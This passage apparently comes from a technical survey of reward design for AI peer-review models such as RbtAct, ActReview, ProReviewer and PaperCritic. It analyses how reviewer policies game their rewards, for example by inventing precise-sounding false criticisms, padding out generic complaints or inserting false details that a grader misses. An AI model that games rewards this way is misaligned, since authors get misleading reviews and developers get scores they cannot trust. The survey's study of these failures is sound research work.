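**Grounding and actionability scales.** Section numbers and quotations make a comment look grounded, and a numbered list of steps makes it look actionable. Consider this comment on the compression paper:

> Table 2 compares the compressed 3-billion-parameter model with an uncompressed 1-billion-parameter model, which distorts the measured loss in accuracy. Please (1) compare each model with its own uncompressed version and (2) update the claim in Section 5.

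Suppose Table 2 already makes the right comparison. The comment is then false, but a judge that sees only the comment would probably give it 5 for both actionability and grounding. The comment might also score well on verifiability, because it includes a reason.

*PRISM* grades each comment from 0 to 2 on five qualities, divides the total by 10, and averages the results over the review's comments. A policy can raise this average by keeping only its highest-scoring comment. *Can We Automate Scientific Reviewing?* uses an older measure, the share of criticised aspects for which the review gives evidence. By definition, a review that criticises nothing gets a perfect score of 1.

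### Scoring accuracy separately

A reward for specificity therefore needs a separate score for whether the comment is correct, and how the two scores are combined matters. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a policy's generic comments are valid 70% of the time and its precise ones 40%. Generic comments score 2 out of 5 on the scales, or 0.4, and precise ones score 5 out of 5, or 1. The policy can also generate precise-sounding criticisms that are never valid.

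| Comment | Scales only | Average of scales and validity | Scales × validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Precise | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Invented | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

With the scales alone, an invented fault gets as much reward as an honest attempt at a precise comment, and takes less work. Averaging the scales with the validity check gives the honest attempt the highest expected reward, but an invented fault still gets almost as much as a generic comment, and would get more if fewer than 60% of the generic comments were valid. Multiplying the two gives an invented fault no reward, provided that the validity check makes no mistakes.

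A reviewer model gets more reward for inventing comments than for writing generic ones if the check accepts all true comments and more than about 32% of false ones. In *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers*, the model best at finding faulty sentences caught 42% of those that experts had marked, and only 17% of the sentences it flagged were among them. Those results are from 2024, when models were much weaker, and the faults included more than false claims. A developer would need to measure a current model's error rate before using it as the check.

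The same experts' labels suggest that a capable reviewer can be specific without making many more mistakes. Inexpert statements were 1.1% of all sentences in human reviews and 0.9% in machine-written ones, and misunderstandings of the paper under review were 1.4% in both. *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* reports that inexpert statements made up 18% of the faults in human reviews and only 7% in machine-written ones, and explains that superficial comments avoid expert-level mistakes. But much of that gap arises because the machine-written reviews had more than twice as many faults per sentence.

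Some newer benchmarks score several qualities separately. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), for example, has a judge model grade each comment's alignment, completeness, actionability, grounding and verifiability. If a comment makes no claim, the judge leaves actionability and verifiability blank, so a neutral statement doesn't raise or lower those two scores.

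## Rewards built from author responses and paper-specific rubrics, 2026

A judge that grades a comment for actionability can only estimate whether the authors could act on it. When a conference publishes author responses, a developer can check what the authors did. If they answer a criticism of the invented compression paper with results for an 8-billion-parameter model, the criticism was clear enough to act on and they thought it was worth the effort. If they answer that the paper already covers the point, the reviewer may have misread the paper.

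### Preferring comments that led to revisions

*RbtAct* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 75,542 comments from ICLR 2024 reviews with the passages of the authors' responses that address them. GPT-5 sorted the responses into five categories, which the table ranks from most to least useful as a sign that a comment is actionable.

| What the authors did | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Made a concrete revision | 44.3% |
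| Promised a specific revision | 10.0% |
| Promised vaguely to revise | 2.7% |
| Defended the paper without changing it | 41.1% |
| Deflected or reframed the criticism | 1.8% |

Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 13,300 human comments. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of outputs and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Both comments in a pair concerned the same paper and the same perspective, such as theory or writing, and the preferred one had drawn a response from higher in the table. DPO needs no reward model. The Llama model also wrote no comments of its own during training, so it could learn only from contrasts between human-written comments.

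RbtAct writes one comment at a time, on a perspective the user chooses. Three experienced reviewers rated its comments on 50 papers. Preference training raised actionability from 3.28 to 3.46 out of 5, a statistically significant gain, but specificity barely changed (4.01 to 4.08). GPT-5's comments were about as actionable as RbtAct's and significantly more helpful.

Wu and colleagues also tested a baseline that searched the training data for the human comment closest to the text of the paper under review and returned it unchanged, even though it was about a different paper. GPT-5, acting as judge, gave these borrowed comments 3.45 for specificity and 3.80 for grounding. RbtAct got 3.71 and 4.05, and Qwen3-32B, which was given the right paper, got only 3.36 for specificity. Either many human comments fit a similar paper quite well, or the judge doesn't check closely whether a comment fits.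 In both cases, a policy rewarded by this judge could score well with comments that fit many papers.

### Training against generic copies

*GoodPoint* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to about 19,000 ICLR papers. GPT-4.1 labelled a comment as successful if the reviewed paper's authors agreed with it and either promised a revision or deferred the matter to future work. This definition is generous, since a request for more datasets counts as a success even when the authors put it off.

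Mun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on successful comments only, then applied DPO with two kinds of pairs. In the first kind, both items are sets of real comments, and the preferred set has more successes. In the second, the preferred item is a successful comment, and the other is a copy that GPT-5 mini deliberately made worse in one respect, for example by making it inaccurate, rude or generic. To make a copy generic, GPT-5 mini removed every detail of the paper so that the comment would read as boilerplate for any paper in the field.

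The generic copies were the hardest to recognise. A checking model tried to identify which quality each copy had lost, and it was right for at least 94% of every other kind but only 62.5% of the generic ones. It may have confused generic copies with vague ones, which keep the paper's details but drop the concrete request. Mun and colleagues discarded the copies it got wrong.

Thirteen researchers then judged comments on their own papers. Training raised the average specificity from 2.89 to 3.50 out of 5 and helpfulness from 2.25 to 2.77. The researchers agreed with 58% of the trained model's comments and 42% of the original model's, but this difference was not statistically significant, with only about 60 comments per model. Gemini 3 Flash, with no special training, scored higher than both models on every measure, including 4.42 for specificity.

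For a larger automatic evaluation, Mun and colleagues trained a model to predict how authors would respond to a comment. They suspect that it accepted some generic comments too readily, as one would expect, since few authors deny that more experiments would help. Their main measure therefore also requires each comment to score well for accuracy, grounding in the paper, tone and priority. Training raised the success rate on this measure from 8.0% to 14.7%, while GPT-5.2 reached 45.8%. Using the response predictor alone as a reward would probably encourage generic criticism.

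### Criticisms that are easy to satisfy

Authors are not neutral judges of the criticism they respond to. They write their responses in a hurry, for people who are about to decide on their paper, and both teams acknowledge that this can distort what authors concede or promise. Authors have much more to lose by admitting a fatal flaw than by granting a harmless request.

The RbtAct data fit this worry. Authors made or specifically promised a revision after 72% of comments on writing and presentation, but only 51% of those on more substantial matters and 43% of those on novelty. Wu and colleagues reply that their pairs never mix perspectives, so a remark about typos can't rank above an objection to a proof. That removes the crudest form of the problem, but within the experiments perspective, "please add one more dataset" can still rank above "these experiments cannot test the claim", because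 authors can add a dataset in a week.

GoodPoint's results suggest how such a preference might change a model. After DPO, successful comments about novelty disappeared. Successful comments that didn't match a point shared by several human reviewers became 1.9 times as common, and those that asked for more datasets became 2.7 times as common. These are relative changes, possibly from small numbers, and the requests may have been quite specific, since they had passed the check for grounding.

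The labels are also noisy. Two members of the GoodPoint team checked 111 comments and agreed 87% of the time on whether the authors had accepted the criticism. They would have agreed about as often by chance (a kappa of 0), because nearly every label was "accepted". Mun and colleagues prefer a statistic that corrects for this imbalance, and its value is 0.75. Still, training depends on telling rejected criticisms from accepted ones, and the two members did not agree on the rare rejections.

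### Splitting diagnosis from suggestion

Author responses exist only for criticisms that human reviewers made, so they can't directly label the criticisms a model writes during reinforcement learning. In *ActReview*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead used the responses to write reference answers and then scoring rules.

One study collected about 40,000 weaknesses, each paired with the authors' response, from 15,819 papers at ICLR, NeurIPS and EMNLP, and split reviewing into two tasks. In the first, the model receives a paper and one of 17 weakness labels, such as "Insufficient or Narrow Experimental Evaluation", and diagnoses the problem, or writes nothing if the paper has no such weakness. In the second, it receives a diagnosis and suggests what to revise, where, how, and with what result.

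GPT-5.4 produced the training examples by rewriting each weakness and response as comments from an initial reviewer. As with DeepReview, the trained model learns to imitate advice based on information a reviewer wouldn't have. Human auditors accepted 84.8% of 500 rewritten examples. The most common fault was a suggestion that the authors' response didn't clearly support.

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 90% of the examples and kept 10% for reinforcement learning. They say they added GRPO because the fine-tuned model could still produce "fluent but generic feedback".

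Their automatic specificity score doesn't show that GRPO fixed this. It gives a diagnosis 1 point for each reference to a section, table or the like, 0.5 for each different acronym and 0.3 for each number. The average fell from 0.96 after fine-tuning to 0.57 after GRPO, although the paper describes specificity as improving. The fall isn't good evidence that the diagnoses became more generic either, because "Section 4 should discuss GPU memory" would earn at least 1.5 points on any paper.

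### A rubric for each paper and weakness

GPT-5.4 wrote a separate rubric for every training example, and Ma and colleagues froze these rubrics before GRPO began. To write each one, GPT-5.4 read the weakness, passages from the paper and a pool of candidate answers: the rewritten reference, an answer of its own, and several answers sampled from the fine-tuned model. The references showed what a good answer would contain. The fine-tuned model's weaker answers showed how it tended to fail on that paper, so the rubric could penalise those specific failures.

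Each rubric has hard constraints and soft requirements with weights that add up to 1. GPT-5.4 scores each soft requirement from 1 to 5. The policy samples eight answers, and each earns

> Reward = 0 if it breaks a hard constraint; otherwise, the sum of weight × (score − 1) ÷ 4

Suppose the rubric for the compression paper has three requirements: noticing that the abstract claims the method works at any model size but the experiments cover only two small models (weight 0.5), noticing that the loss in accuracy grows with model size (0.3), and avoiding repetition (0.2). The comment "The experimental evaluation is limited" might score 2, 1 and 5, for a reward of 0.125 + 0 + 0.2, or about 0.33. The specific comment might score 5, 5 and 4, for a reward of 0.95. An answer that mentions the authors' response, which an initial reviewer could not have seen, gets 0 however good the rest of it is. Other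 hard constraints give 0 to answers that use the wrong format, discuss the wrong weakness or invent content.

One published example compares two rubrics for a paper about point clouds, which are sets of points that describe a shape. The generic rubric rewards saying that the evaluation is limited and that more experiments would help, so any stock complaint satisfies it. The paper-specific rubric rewards noticing that the authors judged a synthetic experiment only by eye and never tested noisy or partly hidden shapes. It also penalises complaints about missing classification baselines, which are irrelevant to the paper.

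To test the rubrics, Ma and colleagues trained versions of the model with different rewards and had GPT-5.4 score the results.

| Training | Diagnosis, overall | Suggestion, actionability | Suggestion, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| GRPO with one fixed rubric per task | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| GRPO with a judge's direct scores | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO with paper-specific rubrics | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

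Training with the fixed rubric worked no better than skipping reinforcement learning, even though the rubric called for very low scores for generic advice. Ryu and colleagues got a similarly weak result with a judge instructed to penalise generic criticism. GPT-5.4 wrote the training data and the rubrics and also graded this comparison, which may favour the last row.

When GPT-5.4 scores a soft requirement, it is given the requirement and the answer but not the paper. A real flaw that the rubric doesn't list adds little to the score, and an invented detail can go unpenalized unless the rubric or a hard constraint catches it.

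### Comparison with other reviewers

Human annotators compared ActReview's answers with those of other systems on 200 examples. The table gives the percentage of comparisons ActReview won, with ties counted as half a win.

| Opponent | Diagnosis: specificity and grounding | Diagnosis: technical accuracy | Suggestion: actionability | Suggestion: technical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReviewer | 66.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 69.4 |
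| OpenReviewer | 69.1 | 69.1 | 74.5 | 64.7 |
| RbtAct | 58.7 | 64.4 | 54.5 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.8 | 49.6 | 56.3 | 51.3 |

ActReview clearly beat DeepReviewer and OpenReviewer, which were trained to write whole reviews rather than answer questions about one weakness. Its lead over RbtAct was smaller and could be due to chance on actionability. It tied with GPT-5.1 on technical accuracy, and with 200 examples, their other differences are within the margin of error. The test includes only weaknesses for which the authors proposed a concrete fix, so it leaves out irreparable flaws and unresolved disputes about novelty. The objection about easy criticisms therefore applies to the benchmark as well as the training data.

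A second human evaluation did not use author responses. Reviewers found weaknesses in 50 papers from 2025 and 2026 without seeing the original discussion, which gave 175 examples. ActReview's suggestions were rated more likely than GPT-5.1's to resolve the weakness (1.70 against 1.23 out of 2), but its answers contained technical errors about as often (28% against 29%). In 17% of answers, ActReview presented one possible revision as if it were the only one, three times GPT-5.1's rate. Ma and colleagues suspect that the revision-oriented training data caused this, which is plausible because each example pairs a weakness with a remedy.

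GRPO does seem to have reduced one kind of error, technically invalid suggestions. In a sample of 100 examples, these appeared in 20% of answers with a concrete suggestion after fine-tuning and 10% after GRPO.

### When the paper does not have the weakness

A model that relies on stock criticisms should report whatever weakness it is asked to look for. Ma and colleagues tested this with 360 pairs of a paper and a weakness the paper doesn't have. They chose weakness labels that no reviewer of the paper had raised, preferably from a broad category that no reviewer had mentioned, and kept a pair only if GPT-5.4 found no sign of the weakness in the full paper. Human judgments matched GPT-5.4's on 27 of the 29 pairs checked.

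All models had the same instruction to answer "None" if the weakness was absent. A model could pass the first test by never criticising, so the table also shows how often each model gave a criticism when a reviewer had raised the weakness.

| Model | Stays silent when the weakness is absent | Answers when a reviewer raised it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepReviewer | 12.2% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 31.4% | 98.1% |
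| Qwen3-32B | 39.7% | 96.7% |
| ActReview, fine-tuned only | 71.4% | 96.2% |
| ActReview, after GRPO | 78.3% | 95.4% |

These differences would matter a lot to someone using the models to check a paper for all 17 weaknesses. If a paper had four of them, ActReview would on average raise complaints about roughly 3.8 of the four and 2.8 of the thirteen the paper didn't have, so 58% of its complaints would at least concern a real weakness. The figure would be 31% for GPT-5.1 and 25% for DeepReviewer.

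Most of ActReview's advantage was already present after fine-tuning. GRPO added 6.9 points, about twice the standard error if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. Neither stage included examples in which silence was the right answer. Ma and colleagues think the models learned to stay silent because training pushed them to assert only what the paper supports and didn't reward invented content. This is plausible, but they didn't test the original Qwen model, which may already have had some of this ability.

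DeepReviewer's 12% may partly reflect trouble with the unfamiliar instruction. The test is also fairly easy in one respect, because weaknesses from a category the reviewers didn't mention are further from the paper's real faults than, say, a missing ablation in a paper whose reviewers complained about baselines.

When asked about formatting problems in a paper on reinforcement learning, ActReview generated a comment that the results in Table 7 lacked consistent axis labels, although tables don't have axes. This published failure is not generic in the usual sense. It would score well on grounding and actionability, and a count of stock phrases wouldn't detect it, but the abstention test did.

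### Rewarding the revision instead of the critique

Another option is to have a model carry out the advice and reward the critique for what comes of it. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, compared three such designs for creative writing and research reports, though not for peer review. One model writes a draft, a critic comments on it, and the first model revises. They trained 8-billion-parameter critics with GRPO and one of three rewards:

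- **How the critique reads:** a judge grades it for specificity, actionability and similar qualities without seeing the revision.
- **Whether the revision is better:** a judge who doesn't see the critique gives 1 if the revision beats the draft, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it is worse.
- **Both together:** a judge sees the draft, critique and revision, and grades whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the reviser followed it, and whether that aspect improved.

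They then measured how much the revisions improved on a writing benchmark, where the drafts averaged 72.33 out of 100.

| Feedback given to the reviser | Improvement |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to revise | 0.97 |
| The same generic critique for every draft | 1.01 |
| A trained critic's comments on a different draft | 0.55 |
| Critic rewarded for how the critique reads | 1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for a better revision | 2.11 |
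| Critic rewarded for both together | 2.78 |

The generic critique helped no more than asking for another draft. It could still receive a reward based only on the revision, because second drafts tend to be better anyway. If a generic critique leads to a slightly better draft and a specific one to a much better draft, both get a reward of 1, so GRPO does not reinforce the specific one more. The joint reward avoids this because it depends on whether the improvement was in the aspect that the critique addressed.

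Rewarding revisions also brings back the problem of easy requests. In one example from Kim and colleagues, a larger critic proposed a coordinated redesign of a story, and a judge rated this critique above a smaller critic's list of local changes (9.00 against 8.33 out of 10). But the reviser scored only 3.50 for following the redesign advice, against 8.75 for the local changes. The gap would be wider for a scientific paper, because a language model can clarify a paragraph in seconds, but unless it can run experiments, it can answer a request for results from an 8-billion-parameter model only by promising them or making them up.

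## Rewards for gathering evidence and for single criticisms, June to November 2026

A reviewer that reads a paper once and then writes keeps no record of what it checked. ProReviewer and InternReviewer, two systems from the summer of 2026, work in steps instead, and part of their reward depends on how they gather evidence. PaperCritic, which followed in November, writes its criticisms in one pass, but its reward depends on whether each one is true, serious and specific.

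### An agent with a log

In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent, meaning a language model that chooses its own next action. The agent reads the paper under review one section at a time or searches it for a phrase. It records claims, open questions and notes in a log. Each claim has a status, such as supported, weak or invalid, which the agent can change as it reads on. The software rejects any strength or weakness in the final review that doesn't cite entries in the log.

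The agent first learned from investigations that a much larger Qwen model had reconstructed from human reviews. Fang and colleagues then applied GRPO with a four-part reward. The agent loses a point for an invalid step, such as citing a log entry that doesn't exist or finishing before it has read all the main sections. It gains a point for a complete review, which has a summary, at least one strength, at least one weakness and a rating. The third part is a judge model's score for technical depth and grounding, and the fourth rewards a rating close to the human average. The judge's scores were added only in the second phase of training, after the agent had learned from the other three parts.

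The rating part subtracts only a ninth of the error from 1, so a rating that is off by 1.5 points still earns 0.83. If papers' average ratings vary about as much as they did at ICLR 2025, a reviewer that always gave the overall mean would earn about 0.89. ProReviewer scored 0.88 on 1,000 papers from ICLR 2026, which shows no particular skill at rating.

Reinforcement learning raised the share of correctly formatted reviews from 29.2% to 98.7%. The average quality score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.19 to 0.57. Better formatting explains much of that increase, since the score rose less, from 0.43 to 0.58, among correctly formatted reviews. Fang and colleagues also rebuilt ReviewRL with the same base model, training stages and reward functions as ProReviewer, and it scored 0.49. Because the rewards were the same, they can't explain ProReviewer's lead, which probably comes from its log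 and step-by-step reading.

The log also shows what the agent noticed but left out of its review. Fang and colleagues tested ProReviewer on papers into which Dycke and Gurevych had inserted logical errors. Its reviews identified 27% of the errors, compared with 21% for the best of the other systems. Fang and colleagues then examined 50 cases in which the review missed an altered conclusion. In 44% of these cases, the agent had recorded the problem in its log but listed other weaknesses in its review. In one example, the agent marked a claim as weak in the log because the conclusion overstated the results, but in the review it criticized only missing baselines and limited ablations.

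In that case the agent had a specific criticism but submitted generic ones. A complete review needs only one weakness of any kind, and the reward does not compare the weaknesses in the review with the most serious ones in the log.

### Structure before substance

InternReviewer, which Su and colleagues released in August, has 30 billion parameters and searches an index of about 593,000 computer science papers before it writes. They trained it by reinforcement learning alone, without fine-tuning it on human reviews first. Its reward is a plain sum:

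> Total reward = similarity to a human review + format + tool use + citations

A reward model called POLAR-7B scores the similarity. The format reward is highest for a review that has all five required sections and between 2,000 and 10,000 characters. The tool reward is 1 for one or two searches, −1 for none and −0.6 for three or more. Half of the citation reward depends on whether the citations in the text match the reference list, and the other half on whether every reference is a paper the search returned. A single invented reference lowers the reward by a full point.

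The table gives the average of each part before and after training. The similarity figures are approximate because they come from applying the reward's formula to average scores.

| Part of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| Tool use | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Citations match the reference list | −0.93 | 0.79 |
| References come from the search | −0.82 | 0.86 |
| Similarity to a human review | −0.46 | −0.18 |

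The format and tool rewards reached their maximum within about the first 100 of the 800 training steps, and nearly all of the increase in the reward for matching citations came in the same period. The reward for real references rose through almost the whole run, and the similarity reward rose slowly without levelling off. Su and colleagues conclude that the model learned structure first and then substance.

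The format reward is poor evidence for this, since the untrained model already earned 1.49 of a possible 1.5. The citation reward is better evidence, because the model began by breaking the rule and quickly learned to follow it. Group-based training would also tend to produce this order. Once all eight sampled reviews follow a simple rule, that rule stops affecting the comparison, and smaller differences in content begin to affect it.

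Similarity to human reviews accounts for only about 7% of the rise in total reward. A developer watching the total would therefore see a steep early improvement even though the criticisms had probably changed very little.

A citation rule also can't check whether a citation is useful. In Su and colleagues' published example, InternReviewer reviewed a method for speeding up the tree search that some language models use for reasoning. Its one search returned no papers on speeding up tree search. The review then praised the authors for tackling an overlooked bottleneck, and supported this with a paper arguing that language models can't plan. The search had returned that paper, so the reference is real, but it has almost nothing to do with the claim.

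Human judges preferred InternReviewer's reviews to human-written ones in 85% of comparisons, and those of the untrained model in 80%. All the published rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 comparisons per system. If so, the trained model won one more comparison than the untrained model.

### What PaperCritic counts as a good criticism

Ryu and colleagues had PaperCritic assess only whether a paper's evidence supports its claims, and left out novelty, clarity and the overall rating. To find out what makes a criticism of this kind good, they asked seven AI researchers to grade review points, then interviewed them about their reasons. The researchers' answers led to two definitions:

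- A review point is sound if it relies on correct premises, according to the paper or to knowledge in the field.
- A review point is substantive if it gives at least moderately strong reason to doubt one of the paper's main claims or the key evidence behind it.

A criticism's premises are the facts that must be true for it to hold. One false premise makes the whole criticism unsound, even if the rest is right. If a criticism says that the paper lacks some evidence, that premise counts as true when the paper does lack it.

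Neither definition requires a point to be specific. "The experimental evaluation is limited" is a sound comment on the invented compression paper, which tests only two small models. It would probably not count as substantive, because the grading scale gives low severity to a gap that more experiments could easily fill. The comment about the growing loss in accuracy would be both sound and substantive if its numbers were right, but it would be unsound if it gave the loss on the larger model as 6 points instead of 4.

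This strictness makes detail risky, so a reward for soundness alone would favour broad comments from a weak reader.

### The 23,000 labelled points

The training data, PaperSound-23K, has 23,215 review points on 989 papers submitted to ICLR between 2020 and 2023. Human reviewers wrote 62.4% of the points, and GPT-5.2 wrote the rest. GPT-5.4 graded every point for soundness, severity, and how directly it concerns a main claim. It rated 27.1% of the points sound and substantive, 27.9% sound but not substantive, and 45.0% not sound. The last group includes points whose premises it could neither confirm nor refute.

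GPT-5.2 wrote 72.8% of the points that met both definitions. About 52% of its points met them, compared with about 12% of the human reviewers' points. The comparison is not quite fair to the human reviewers, because Ryu and colleagues had told GPT-5.2 to look for weaknesses in the main contributions and to avoid remarks like "The experiments are weak", whereas the human reviewers were writing ordinary reviews. GPT-5.4 may also prefer the way a related model writes.

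Three experts graded 226 of the points independently. Their labels for whether a point met both definitions had an average correlation of 0.597 with each other and 0.624 with GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 is therefore about as reliable as another expert, at least on those seven papers. An overall correlation can still hide a bias towards machine-written points, so a better test would compare the agreement on human points with the agreement on GPT-5.2's.

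The points that met both definitions became the references, the known good criticisms that a trained reviewer should also make. Papers in the test set have about six of these criticisms on average. PaperCritic therefore learns mostly to find the problems that GPT-5.2 found and GPT-5.4 approved.

### An F1 reward with a strict matcher

PaperCritic is a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. Ryu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on the reference points, arranged so that neighbouring points concern different claims where possible. They then used GRPO, with six sampled reviews per paper. Each review earns the F1 score of two estimates:

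> Precision = points that are sound and substantive ÷ all points in the review
>
> Recall = reference points that the review covers ÷ all reference points

Two reward models estimate precision. One scores whether a point is sound, given the paper and the point. The other scores how directly the point concerns a main claim and how severe it is, assuming its premises are true. A third model, the matcher, estimates recall. It accepts a match only if the new point makes essentially the same criticism as the reference point and is at least as specific. According to its instructions, a long point can still be less specific if it raises a broad question or leaves out the reference's particular target.

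Under this rule, the criticism "the experimental evaluation is limited" would normally match none of the compression paper's known flaws. The matcher therefore pushes reviews towards specific points, which the definitions alone do not do.

The soundness model is the weakest part. It began as another copy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose soundness grades had essentially no correlation with GPT-5.4's (−0.06). Training it on GPT-5.4's judgements raised the correlation to a still modest 0.41. The improvement mattered a great deal, because F1 was only 19.7 when Ryu and colleagues trained PaperCritic with the original soundness model.

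### How PaperCritic compares with frontier models

With the better soundness model, PaperCritic reached an F1 of 45.1 on 100 test papers, up from 16.6 after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4 graded the results. The best frontier models had the same main instructions, plus a limit of eight points.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCritic | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0 | 55.2 | 39.3 |
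| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 73.8 | 39.1 |

The figures are averages over papers, so the F1 column isn't the harmonic mean of the other two. Claude Opus 5 found far more of the known problems than PaperCritic, but GPT-5.4 rejected about 70% of Claude Opus 5's points as unsound or minor.

The 95% confidence interval for PaperCritic's lead over DeepSeek is −0.8 to 12.6 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The interval for its lead over Claude Opus 5 is 0.3 to 11.8 points, which only just excludes zero. These intervals account for the choice of test papers but not for variation between training runs, and Ryu and colleagues report only one run. Applying the same method to an 8-billion-parameter model gave a lower F1 of 34.9, which they suspect is due to a weaker base model and less careful tuning.

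PaperCritic's soundness model learned from GPT-5.4, which also graded the test, so PaperCritic might have learned GPT-5.4's quirks. To check, Ryu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash grade the same three models. PaperCritic scored 44.4, DeepSeek 33.3 and Claude Opus 5 33.1, so PaperCritic's lead nearly doubled. This is good evidence that the lead doesn't come from a quirk in GPT-5.4's grading. But GPT still influences recall, because the references stayed the same. Measuring recall only on the human-written references would help.

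The evidence from human experts is much weaker. Seven experts each compared a PaperCritic review with a DeepSeek review of one paper in their field, and five preferred PaperCritic's. If they had chosen at random, PaperCritic would have won five or more comparisons 23% of the time. Each expert also picked the five best points from their two reviews, and 19 of the 35 came from PaperCritic. Random picks would have included about 18 from PaperCritic, because it writes slightly more points than DeepSeek.

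### Reviewing other kinds of document

PaperCritic was trained only on machine learning papers, but it also improved at other reviewing tasks. In the table, the figure for stories is the share of stories for which the feedback addressed the biggest problem. The other figures are F1 scores.

| Task | Original model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in *Nature* family journals | 22.7 | 26.8 | 58.7 |
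| Computer code | 7.2 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Legal contracts | 13.8 | 8.9 | 20.1 |
| Short stories | 78.0 | 74.0 | 90.0 |

Fine-tuning on the reference points made the model worse at the three tasks outside science, but reinforcement learning more than reversed the decline. This suggests that the model learned the style of criticisms of machine learning papers from imitation and something more general from the reward.

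What the model learned is less clear. On code and contracts, nearly all the gain was in recall, and precision rose by about one percentage point. On the *Nature* family papers, precision rose from 34.0 to 76.3. The model may have become better at finding weak evidence, or it may have learned a cautious way of phrasing criticisms that graders seldom reject in any field. Either could explain the gain on the *Nature* family papers.

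### What happens when part of the reward is missing

Ryu and colleagues also trained versions of PaperCritic with parts of the reward removed or replaced. They kept everything else the same, so the results are some of the best evidence on how reward design affects a reviewer.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| Without the matcher | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
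| Without the soundness model | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| Without the substantiveness model | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |
| Precision replaced by the share of points that match a reference | 22.3 | 47.5 | 25.7 |

Without the matcher, the model earns reward for valid, serious points and nothing for covering the known problems. Precision rose to 65.0, but recall fell to 10.3, well below the 25.6 the model had after fine-tuning. This is close to a direct test of the argument that rewarding validity alone favours safe criticism, and the result supports it. The result doesn't show whether the model wrote broader points, fewer points, or the same point several times, any of which would lower recall.

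Without the soundness model in the reward, the reviewer covered 53.0% of the known problems, slightly more than with the full reward, but only 13.1% of its points were sound and substantive, compared with 23.0% after fine-tuning alone. A point can match a reference and still be unsound, for example by raising the right concern about the compression paper but misquoting its results. The reviewer apparently adds false details freely when the reward does not penalize them.

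Removing the substantiveness model reduced performance the least. The references are all substantive, so the matcher already favours serious points. Precision rose slightly, but recall fell.

With the simpler design in the last row, which counts a point as good only if it matches a reference, precision fell by more than half. This design gives no credit for a real problem missing from the references, and it doesn't penalise a false detail in a point that matches one.

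Ryu and colleagues also tried rewarding each point separately. The model wrote one point at a time and received 1 for a good point that covered a new reference, 0.1 for a good point that matched no reference, and −1 for an unsound or repeated point. F1 was 37.1, lower than the 45.1 from rewarding whole reviews, even though a reward for a whole review reinforces its bad points along with its good ones. The way the model wrote also changed, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of reward is better in general.

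### Preference and word overlap as rewards

Two of the baselines used more conventional rewards. One was the win-or-lose reward modelled on ReviewRL's, in which a judge compares the model's review with human-written points about the same paper. The other was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Neither baseline had precision above 25% or recall above about 35%.

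The ROUGE baseline used the same references as PaperCritic, so better references can't explain PaperCritic's lead over it. ROUGE-L gives credit for any shared wording, including phrases that appear in most reviews, and none for the same criticism in different words. It also can't detect a false premise, because a claim such as "the ablation shows that the gain comes from retraining" shares nearly all its words with its negation.

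The preference reward may have failed for a different reason. Each comparison used a random sample of human points, and GPT-5.4 graded only about 12% of human points as meeting both definitions. A fine-tuned model could probably beat such a sample often. If all six of its sampled reviews won, training would have nothing to reinforce.

The rewards also changed the number and length of the points in each review. The ROUGE baseline wrote about eight points per paper, averaging 63 tokens each. The preference baseline wrote five, averaging 99 tokens, and PaperCritic wrote eight, averaging 156. A matcher that requires specificity would naturally encourage longer points, although it is instructed not to judge specificity by length.

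### "Can you" and "but it is unclear that"

PaperCritic's points also began to sound alike. Ryu and colleagues read its output and found three recurring patterns. They counted how often each pattern appeared before and after reinforcement learning, and compared the quality of points with and without the pattern. The last two rows give the difference in percentage points.

| Measure | "Can you" | "But it is unclear that" | Complaint about inconsistent notation |
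|---|---|---|---|
| Share of points before | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Share of points after | 71.9% | 41.9% | 9.5% |
| Difference in share sound | +15.5 | +10.8 | −25.1 |
| Difference in share matching a reference | +6.0 | +7.1 | −12.5 |

This is the most direct evidence so far that a reward can narrow how a reviewer writes. A typical PaperCritic review has eight points, and almost six of them contain "can you". The phrase never appears in the fine-tuned model's reviews of the same 100 papers.

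A phrase can be too rare to show up in a test and still be common enough to appear repeatedly in training. PaperCritic's training sampled more than 10,000 reviews, with perhaps 60,000 points or more. A phrase that occurred once in 2,000 points would probably be absent from the fine-tuned model's 580 or so test points but would appear dozens of times in training.

Criticisms with repeated wording can still be specific to a paper. One of the published examples concerns a defence against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model. PaperCritic generated a request for quantitative evidence that certain artificial examples lie in the region of the model's internal representations that the backdoor occupies, and not just in some generally adversarial direction. GPT-5.4 rated this point as sound and matched it to a reference. The criticism would fit few other papers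 unchanged, although its general form, a request for evidence that one thing really does another, would fit almost any paper that makes a claim.

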